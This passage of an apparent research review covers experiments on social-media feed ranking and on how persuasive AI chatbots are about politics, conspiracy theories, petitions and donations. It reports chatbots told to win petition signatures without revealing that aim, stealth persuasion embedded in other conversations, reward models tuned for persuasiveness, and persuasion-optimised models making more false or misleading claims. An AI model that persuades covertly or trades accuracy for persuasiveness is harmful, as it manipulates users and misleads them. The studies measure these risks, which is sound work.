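The effects on time spent were tiny and mixed. Participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, so a platform's own ranking doesn't always keep people there longest. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups shown extra news or posts that defied stereotypes. The experiment had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. It also had no detectable effect on knowledge of the news, even in the group shown more of it.

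An effect of 0.027 SD is very small, and the result is so close to the threshold of significance that a repeat could easily find no effect. Stray and colleagues reply that a company could apply a new ranking to every user and leave it on indefinitely. They cite a review in which other attempts to reduce hostility between parties achieved an average shift of 5.4 degrees, but most of those were single sessions that would be hard to repeat for millions of people. They also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so many participants must still have seen the ordinary ranking for much of the day. A full change might therefore do more, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

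The experiments by Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. changed affective polarisation slightly, while the one by Gauthier et al. didn't change it. These results are compatible, because a ranking that targets hostile posts directly should affect hostility more than a switch between two feeds that both contain many such posts.

### Lost time, regret and well-being

The Meta and X experiments both found that ranking makes people use a platform more. To find out whether the extra use is bad for them, researchers have mostly paid people to stop using a platform.

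The largest such study was also part of the 2020 Meta project. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and offered about a quarter of them $150 to leave the platform for the six weeks before the election. The control group got $25 to leave for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of the same kind of study. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

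Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, though the Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the gain was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook gain was about 22% of the average benefit of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. That is a fair amount for something free, but few people would notice it from week to week.

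Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram brought an improvement of 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. This fits the common worry that Instagram harms young women. However, the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

Phone data from some participants give reason to doubt that the harm comes from lost time. People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total app use fell by only about 9 minutes because they moved most of that time to other apps. People who left Instagram moved all of it to other apps. If they felt better, it can't have been because they spent less time on their phones. Something about Instagram itself must have been slightly worse for them than whatever they replaced it with.

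Smaller trials have produced conflicting results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total and found that cutting down on social media reduced symptoms of depression by 0.25 SD. Another team pooled trials of giving up social media altogether and found no significant effect on pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*.

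The results may differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes, such as depressive symptoms and enthusiasm. Expectations may matter too, because participants know they have given up social media, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having the control group quit for a week as well. They found that quitting reduced how depressed people felt by only 0.039 SD for Facebook and 0.026 SD for Instagram. However, their participants gave up a single platform and could move to its competitors. The small estimates are more trustworthy for adults who leave one platform for a few weeks, but cutting down on all social media could have a larger benefit.

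These studies also don't isolate the recommender system. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranking, but also family photos, local groups and arguments with relatives. The experiments that changed only the ranking, by Gauthier and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues, found no effect on well-being. Whatever harm social media does may therefore come as much from the product as a whole as from the order of the posts.

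Regret is harder to measure than mood. When Sunstein (2026) asked Americans about Facebook in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, the median user said they would pay $5 a month to use it but would want $99 to give it up. One explanation is that many people consider their time there wasted and so won't pay for it. Sunstein admits that people could equally have given a low figure to protest against being charged for something that has always been free.

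He also discusses an earlier trial by Allcott and others, in which Facebook users who left the site for four weeks became happier, less anxious and less depressed, but knew less about politics. The median payment they wanted for a second month away was about $86, not far below the $100 that people had asked for at the start. They may not have noticed that they felt better, or they may have missed things that a mood scale doesn't measure, such as news of their relatives.

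An attempt to limit use of a feed can also increase it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted short videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest between 1 and 5 a.m. Compared with a randomly chosen control group, users who were shown more of these videos increased their late-night use by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18% during the week of the campaign, and some of the increase lasted for weeks afterward. Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. In their explanation, these users reacted to the reminders, and the system learned from their reactions and kept showing them celebrity videos after the reminders stopped.

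An ordinary pop-up may be safer, since it doesn't give the system another video to learn from. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested interruptions to endless scrolling on 104 people for a week. For the most impulsive participants, a plain pop-up worked better than visual or vibrating signals that grew stronger over several minutes.

### What trials on individual users miss

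Most of these trials change one person's feed, or remove one person from a platform, while everybody else carries on as before. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) found that people can value a platform very differently if others leave it too. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about a plan in which all participating students at the same university would leave together. The average TikTok user would pay $24 to make that happen, and the average Instagram user $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something.

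Many of these students seem to use the apps mainly because the others do, and the most common reason they gave for staying was the fear of missing out. When the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps, students on average wanted to keep them in both cases, so the result doesn't just come from a general dislike of technology companies. It may not hold for all users, however. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students who doubted that the joint shutdown would happen may have answered carelessly. (Those who thought it more likely were, if anything, keener on it.)

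Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that the trials mostly study adults who quit social media for a few weeks while their friends remain. People who blame social media for the decline in teenagers' mental health are talking about the effects of a whole generation joining and staying for years. Quitting may not undo the effects of joining. A girl who starts comparing herself with influencers at 13 may still do it at 16, three weeks after closing her account. The X experiment found a similar asymmetry in politics, with a strong effect in one direction and none in the other.

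Trials that take individuals off a platform can also miss effects that spread through a group. If a boy leaves Instagram but his classmates stay, they may still show him posts, arrange parties without him, and pass on their own low moods. He would count as unexposed in a trial, even though Instagram was still affecting him. Felton doesn't claim that social media caused the decline, and his argument can't establish that it did. It means only that small effects in these trials are compatible with either a large or a small effect overall.

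The experiments also don't show how people who write posts would respond if a platform changed everyone's feed. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, about 1,400 participants had a feed that moved insults down. A politician with a million followers had no reason to become politer for so few readers, and almost certainly didn't know about the change. If X made the same change for everyone, her insults would reach fewer people, and she might try something else. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the benefits larger, which is plausible, but people might also learn to phrase the same attacks in language the software counts as compassionate.

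Users influence one another's feeds through the ranking too. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site to study this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. In their model, a click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a "highlight", similar to a like or share, adds 1 + η. If η is 100, one highlighted click counts as much as 101 ordinary ones. People with extreme views highlight more often, so the articles they choose rise to the top, where more moderate readers click on them because they come first. Personalisation strengthens the effect by giving less weight to clicks from people with different politics.

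D'Ignazi and colleagues then let hundreds of people use the site. With strong personalisation and a strong reward for highlights, readers chose more extreme and more polarised news than they did with a neutral ranking. The study measured clicks, not opinions, and the reward of 100 was very high, although the effect was in the same direction in simulations over a wide range of settings. An ordinary trial could miss this effect if its treatment and control groups both use a platform where past clicks have already pushed extreme articles up the ranking, because the effect would be present in both groups.

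Felton suggests randomising whole communities instead of individuals. The joint shutdown that Bursztyn and colleagues described to students would be a start, if it were carried out at randomly chosen universities and the others served as a comparison. Economists have come closest with a natural experiment based on Facebook's spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005. Allcott and colleagues report that its arrival made students' mental health worse, but Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the ranking of posts did not cause the harm. Felton thinks that trials on whole communities could also be valuable for studying widespread access to generative AI, because people who never use a chatbot may still hear its arguments from friends who do.

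## How strongly chatbots persuade in experiments

In the feed experiments, researchers changed which posts people saw and then checked whether their politics had changed. In chatbot experiments, researchers usually try to change people's minds directly. Nearly all of these experiments test overt persuasion, in which the chatbot argues for a position throughout the conversation.

### The standard design

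To test whether a chatbot can raise support for a road charge, researchers usually ask people to rate the charge both before and after a conversation of five to fifteen minutes. They recruit the participants through a survey company and pay them for their time. As in any randomised experiment, there is a control group, which here has a neutral chat. The effect is the change in the persuasion group minus the change in the control group:

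effect = (after − before, persuasive chat) − (after − before, neutral chat)

If average support goes from 40 to 52 in the persuasion group and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the effect is 11 points. The control group has a neutral chat because people's answers drift when they are asked twice, and because a few minutes with a fluent, polite chatbot might make anyone more agreeable.

The first rating makes the result much more precise. People disagree widely about road charges, and most of that disagreement existed before the experiment. Suppose the ratings have an SD of 25 points and the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.9. Once the researchers use each person's first rating to predict the second, the unexplained SD is only

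25 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 11 points

and they need about a fifth as many participants for the same precision.

A weakness of this design is that participants can usually tell which answer the chatbot argued for, and some may give it out of politeness. Giving the control group a neutral chat doesn't solve this, because people in that group heard no argument and so have no such reason to change their answers. Asking everyone again weeks or months later is a better check.

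### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of the current research follows from an experiment on people who believe conspiracy theories, whom psychologists had thought almost impossible to persuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised each theory in a statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the person's reasons and rating and instructed it to argue against the theory. The conversation took three rounds and about eight minutes, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

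Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27% of the people who argued with the chatbot ended up below 50, meaning they no longer leaned towards believing the theory, compared with 2% of the control group. The chatbot also reduced belief in political theories. For example, belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election fell by about 11 points. People who considered their theory extremely important to their view of the world moved less, by about 6 points, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points.

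In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published a correction to their data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, where the original paper counted 2,190, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. (The figures in points above come from the original analysis.)

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the once common idea that evidence has little effect on believers because conspiracy theories meet psychological needs, such as a wish for certainty. Costello and colleagues suspect that earlier attempts to change believers' minds failed because they were too general. A leaflet about the moon landings may not deal with the one photograph that bothers a particular reader, while a chatbot can address it directly. But the experiment compared a tailored argument with no argument, so it doesn't show how much the tailoring helped. The conditions also favoured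 persuasion, because the facts supported the chatbot's arguments and the study included only people who rated their theory above 50, whose ratings had plenty of room to fall.

### Voters and candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale and talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of the two. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters who got the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who got the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards him.

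The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and asked people in all three countries how they would vote if the election were that day.

| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Effect on share who would vote for that candidate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
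| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures compare people who talked to opposing chatbots, so they include both any votes one chatbot won for a candidate and any votes the other took away. Compared with what people had said before the conversation, the pro-Carney chatbot raised his share by 5.0 points and the pro-Harris chatbot raised hers by 2.1.

The largest shifts were among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Their support moved by more than 10 points on the 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). This makes sense, because few people have spent years debating psychedelics, whereas nearly every American adult has an opinion of Trump. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about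 politics were the easiest to persuade.

A shift of two or three points on Harris and Trump is large by the standards of campaigns, since Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. A referee quoted in the peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the paper, pointed out that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. The objection is fair for the preference scale, but it applies less to the answers about voting, which change only when a person switches candidates or stops being undecided.

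The US chatbots hardly changed the candidate preferences of people who already agreed with them, but they raised these people's stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, mostly among those who weren't already certain to vote. They had no detectable effect on the other side's likelihood of voting.

Another experiment suggests that chatbots are better at weakening a view than at strengthening it. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, had GPT-4 reinforce, challenge or neutrally discuss people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. It lowered people's confidence in their beliefs by about 4 points on average, and did so more reliably than it raised confidence. The difference remained 10 to 21 days later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, which seems to describe the same experiment with a larger sample, found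 no evidence that GPT-4 strengthened people's views.

This may be partly because someone who is already 90% sure has little room to become surer. People can also lose confidence without changing sides. Someone who goes from 80% to 76% sure that immigration is too high still thinks it is too high, although she may be more open to the next argument she hears.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

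Lin and colleagues could compare their results only with advertisements that other researchers had tested on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots and an advertisement in the same experiment. They ran two studies with 19,145 people and seven models in total. In the first, some participants watched a 43-second video in favour of letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Others discussed the policy with one of four models, and the control group watched an unrelated video.

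The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, ranging from 18.8 for xAI's Grok 4 to 22.4 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

Chatbots in the study also argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, which lowered support for the increase by 13.6 points. This was meant to be a second comparison with an advertisement, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. Chen and colleagues used an earlier study for the comparison, in which an advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two samples. The tuition result is much better evidence because it doesn't rely on a separate study.

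These numbers are far bigger than Lin and colleagues' two or three points on Harris and Trump, partly because they are measured differently. A person who moves one step on a five-point scale, from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree", counts as a new supporter. On the full scale, the chatbots moved views on tuition by 0.57 of a step. The scale has four steps from end to end, so this equals about 14 points out of 100, and the advertisement's 0.41 of a step equals about 10. A 14-point shift is still several times the shift on Harris and Trump, which again suggests that the subject matters a great deal.

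The chatbot also had much more time, since its conversations could last over eight minutes, more than ten times as long as the video. This would matter to a campaign choosing between the two, because voters have to keep typing to a chatbot, which takes more effort than watching an advertisement. However, the study required everyone to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, so the advertisement had a more captive audience than it would get on television.

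In the second study, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against whatever the participant already thought about tuition or the minimum wage. Relative to the control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded an average of 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error on these averages overlap, but the order was the same for both issues. All four models had larger effects when they argued for the liberal side. This could be because they argue better for liberal policies, or because the people who heard the liberal case, all of whom had started out against it, were easier to move.

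### Chatbots against human persuaders

A person might persuade someone just as well as a chatbot that moves them by 13 points in a quarter of an hour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. The team came mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

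The researchers offered £1,000 to the best performer in each group of human persuaders except the random laypeople. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds to persuade strangers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policies that everyone would argue about. The professional canvassers, tested in a later study, had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

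| Human persuaders | Number | Pay per hour | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

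The AI's own effect was about 13 points in every comparison. Averages can hide a few brilliant individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each layperson and debater separately. None of them was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking with a person from one of the human groups. (Someone who went from 45 to 55 counts the same here as someone who went from 5 to 95.)

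Random members of the public, with no training or preparation, had more than a third of the AI's persuasive effect, and elite debaters had nearly two-thirds. Much of a chatbot's effect therefore seems to come simply from having a one-to-one conversation about the subject, which anyone could do. Campaigns seldom hold such conversations because they would have to pay someone for every quarter of an hour. A chatbot removes most of that cost, which may matter more than its five-point lead over elite debaters.

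The format also favored the AI in some ways. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with almost no delay, whereas the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared text. When a further study limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters disappeared. Canvassers normally work in person, where they can see people's faces and hear their tone of voice. The results show that AI is better at persuading strangers by text message, but the outcome could be different in person.

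### Getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), much the same team tested whether chatbots could get people to do something that takes more effort than moving a slider from 40 to 53. The participants were 14,779 British adults, and the petitions were real, on issues such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The models were told to get people to sign without revealing that this was their aim. Signing required a name, an email address and consent to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. People who started the form but didn't finish it counted as not having signed.

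A chatbot conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a neutral chat. People in the first experiment also gave 8p more of a study bonus to the organisation. These effects are larger than many that Hackenburg and colleagues found when they reviewed other petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers.

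The second experiment compared eight prompts for getting people to sign. One had the model stir up sympathy or outrage, another had it help the person plan when and how to sign, and others had it appeal to the fear of later regret or to facts about the issue. All eight increased signatures. The prompt that let the model mix all the methods had the largest effect, a gain of 23.7 points. Facts about the issue had the smallest, 16.2 points, although they were among the best methods for changing opinions.

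How much a version of the chatbot changed opinions had little relation to how many signatures it collected. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight prompts in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. They could be right, but the second correlation is very imprecise because it is based on only eight points. By the usual approximation, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight prompts also had fairly similar effects on signing, so there was little variation for opinion change to predict.

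Their other piece of evidence is more convincing. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the US election, where chatbots changed the preferences of opponents and made supporters more likely to vote. A woman who has disliked factory farming for years may not need persuading, only to be asked to sign. A survey of her opinions before and after the conversation would then record no change, even though the chatbot had led her to sign.

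The last of the four studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans* measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants got a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after the conversation. People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more.

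The widely quoted figure of "three times" compares these increases over the control group. The total amounts donated were closer together. The ratio is also uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5p or as high as 11.6p. The AI's lead of 14.7p is more certain, with a margin of error of about 3.4p either way. But most people are fairly willing to give away part of a pound they received a few minutes ago, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would triple the number of people who set up a monthly direct debit.

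### What is left months later

Each of these teams, apart from Chen and colleagues, went back to at least some of its participants. The results vary a lot.

| What the chatbot changed | Time since the conversation | Part of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Practically all |
| Preference between Harris and Trump | About 1 month | About a third |
| Views on British policies | 10 months (median) | About 14% |
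| Donations to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The policy figures come from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back and 2,782 people rated their policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had been 12.9 points straight after the conversation. It was now 1.9 points, so the part that remained was

1.9 / 12.9 ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. (The rounded figures give slightly more.) On average, then, someone whom the AI had moved from 40 to 53 would be back at about 42. The margin of error runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the true share could be as little as 3% or as much as a quarter. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points.

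A single conversation of about 15 minutes with a chatbot still had a measurable effect ten months later, which is remarkable for such a short exchange. It is also unlikely that people had merely been polite, since few would remember after ten months which answer they were supposed to give. But the remaining effect was small, at 1.9 points, and anyone who quotes the initial 12.9 points as though the effect were permanent overstates the AI's influence about sevenfold.

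Nobody knows when most of the loss happened. If the effect had shrunk at a constant rate, it would have halved about every three and a half months, and more than 80% would have remained after the first month. The American voters had lost two-thirds of their shift by then, which suggests that opinions may fall back quickly at first and then level off. However, the subjects were different, and those voters were in the middle of a presidential campaign, which gave them new reasons every day to return to their old preference.

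Unlike the other studies, the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues found no significant fading after ten days or two months. Even if everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been about 13 points. Perhaps people can't easily unlearn why a particular piece of evidence is wrong, whereas an opinion on a tax depends on weighing many considerations, and people gradually forget the ones the chatbot supplied. This explanation would fit Zaller's account of opinions as samples of whatever is in people's heads, but nobody has tested it by following both kinds of belief for the same length of time.

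To see whether the effect on donations had lasted, the researchers gave people another £1 and asked again. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable. Save the Children still had the money from the first time, though, so the fading matters less here. Persuasion aimed at an action only has to last until the person acts. A chatbot that wins someone over ten months before an election will probably have little effect on their vote, while the same conversation on the way to the polling station could keep nearly all of its effect.

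All of these follow-ups concern one conversation, or at most a few, but regular users talk with chatbots every week. Repeated conversations might keep renewing the effect, or people might grow tired of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions researchers still need to test.

### Paid volunteers, typing to strangers

The participants in these experiments had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to have a conversation. People who would close the window as soon as a chatbot mentioned immigration are either missing from the results or counted only as dropouts. A referee of Lin and colleagues' paper raised this problem and added that a real campaign would have to compete with distraction and cynicism. In terms of the influence formula, the experiments measure the shift per person reached but provide almost no evidence about how many people a persuasive chatbot would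 reach. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get 14 minutes of sustained attention from anyone who isn't being paid for it.

The setting was also unusually one-sided, because each participant heard one advocate make one case and gave a rating immediately afterwards. Outside the experiment, a voter who hears a chatbot argue for a road charge may hear a colleague argue against it a few hours later. If both sides of a campaign had equally persuasive chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out, much as the effects of advertisements do now.

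All the conversations took place in writing, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. A voice might make a chatbot more engaging, but it would also deliver information more slowly, since listening to 300 words takes longer than skimming them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text.

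The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Most people would give more weight to a sister or a family doctor than to a champion debater they had never met, so the experiments don't show that AI is more persuasive than the people someone already trusts. Participants also had no history with the chatbot, which they used for about 15 minutes in a survey. None of these experiments tested how much more persuasive a chatbot might be to someone it had already helped with a tax return, a child's fever or a divorce.

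Finally, researchers had told these chatbots to argue for a position, and most participants could see that the chatbots were trying to persuade them. An operator with an agenda might instead slip its arguments into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this in a field experiment and found much less influence than the laboratory results would suggest.

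## What makes a chatbot's arguments persuasive

A chatbot that out-persuades champion debaters might do so because of its size, its training, its instructions, or how much it can write in 15 minutes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments designed to separate these explanations. About 42,000 British adults, many of whom took part more than once, gave 76,977 responses. Each time, they discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average, and rated the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

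A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still kept 36% to 42% of the shift in their views. That is slightly more than the third that American voters kept after discussing Harris and Trump.

### Size, training and instructions

Researchers usually compare the size of models by the computation used to train them. In these experiments, every tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasion. If that trend continued, a model trained with ten times as much computation as the leading ones in the study would have a persuasive effect of about 12.2 points instead of 10.6.

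Among commercial models, however, size predicted very little. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although outside estimates suggest that both of those models are much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was probably as big as the March 2025 version but shifted views by only 8.6 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI changed the model's post-training in between.

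Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training of their own. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no significant difference to how persuasive the models were. Second, they used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would persuade the reader, rather than how much raters would like it. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

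The reward model added 2.3 points to the effect of two open Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, but only 0.6 points on average to the effect of commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the commercial models' drafts were too alike for choosing among them to help much. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical one. A reward model that always picked the best draft would then add about 3.3 points if the standard deviation were 2 points, and half as much if it were 1 point. Writing more drafts would add little, since the best of 20 is on average only 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one.

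With the reward model, a Llama model small enough to run on a good laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that people with few resources could use this method to get around the safeguards on commercial models. The worry is reasonable, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system still depended on a large OpenAI model.

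Finally, the researchers gave each chatbot one of eight prompts at random. The plainest told it to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked it to tell stories, to point out how many people already agreed, or to tie the position to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, which told it to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt. The appeal to moral values did worse than the plain prompt, and so did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens. These techniques may still work well when humans use them, since people may not believe that a chatbot is really listening.

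| Change | Effect without it (pp) | Gain (pp) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15 |
| Reward model added to open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.1 | 36 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report gains of up to 51% from post-training and up to 27% from prompting, with smaller gains from size and personalisation. The 51% is a maximum, and the average gains in the table are well below it. The ranking of these factors also depends on how much larger the next models are. On the same trend, a hundredfold increase in computation would add about 3.2 points, close to the gain from the update of GPT-4o (which was 3.5 points when the researchers also counted the versions with their reward model). However,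 such an increase would be far more expensive than rewriting a prompt.

To estimate how persuasive someone could make a chatbot by combining all these methods, the researchers picked out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training and prompt they expected to work best. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out opposed.

### Counting claims

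The success of the prompt for facts and evidence suggested that the amount of information might explain the other differences too. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o list the fact-checkable claims in every message, which came to 466,769. "London introduced its congestion charge in 2003" would count as such a claim, but "clean air is worth paying for" would not. They then had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted those that scored above 50 as accurate.

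A language model that grades other language models may share their mistakes, so two professional fact-checkers did the same work by hand for 198 messages. GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of theirs, and its accuracy ratings at 0.84. The fact-checkers' counts correlated with each other at 0.78 and their accuracy ratings at 0.67, so GPT-4o's judgements were about as close to theirs as could be expected. However, all 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models in the study, so the check is weaker evidence that the method worked well on models that made more mistakes.

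The prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim went with 0.3 points more persuasion. With only eight prompts, the estimated correlation of 0.77 is very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. The evidence is more convincing across all the combinations of model, training and prompt, where the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect. Among commercial models, it accounted for 75%. The results were much the same when the number of claims was replaced with people's ratings of how much they had learned.

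Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment that used the same persuasion prompt as the *Science* experiments on 60 of the same political positions. The chatbot made 2.0 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 in the *Science* experiments. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the difference, but the older average also includes some very small models and prompts that discouraged argument.

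### More claims, more mistakes

About 81% of the claims in the *Science* experiments were accurate. The share was lower for some of the most persuasive combinations and fell when the prompt asked for facts.

| Model | Accurate claims, prompt for facts | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

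Post-training showed a similar pattern. The update that made GPT-4o more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points, and the reward model lowered the open models' share by 2.2 points. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make them more persuasive. In the 500 conversations that should have been most persuasive, the chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were false or misleading. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or roughly one, were inaccurate.

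False claims might help a chatbot persuade people, because it can invent whatever facts would best support its argument. Or they might be a side effect of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the first possibility by telling one model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive; the estimated effect was 0.7 points lower, well within the margin of error. This is a fairly weak test, since the instruction barely changed how often the model was wrong.

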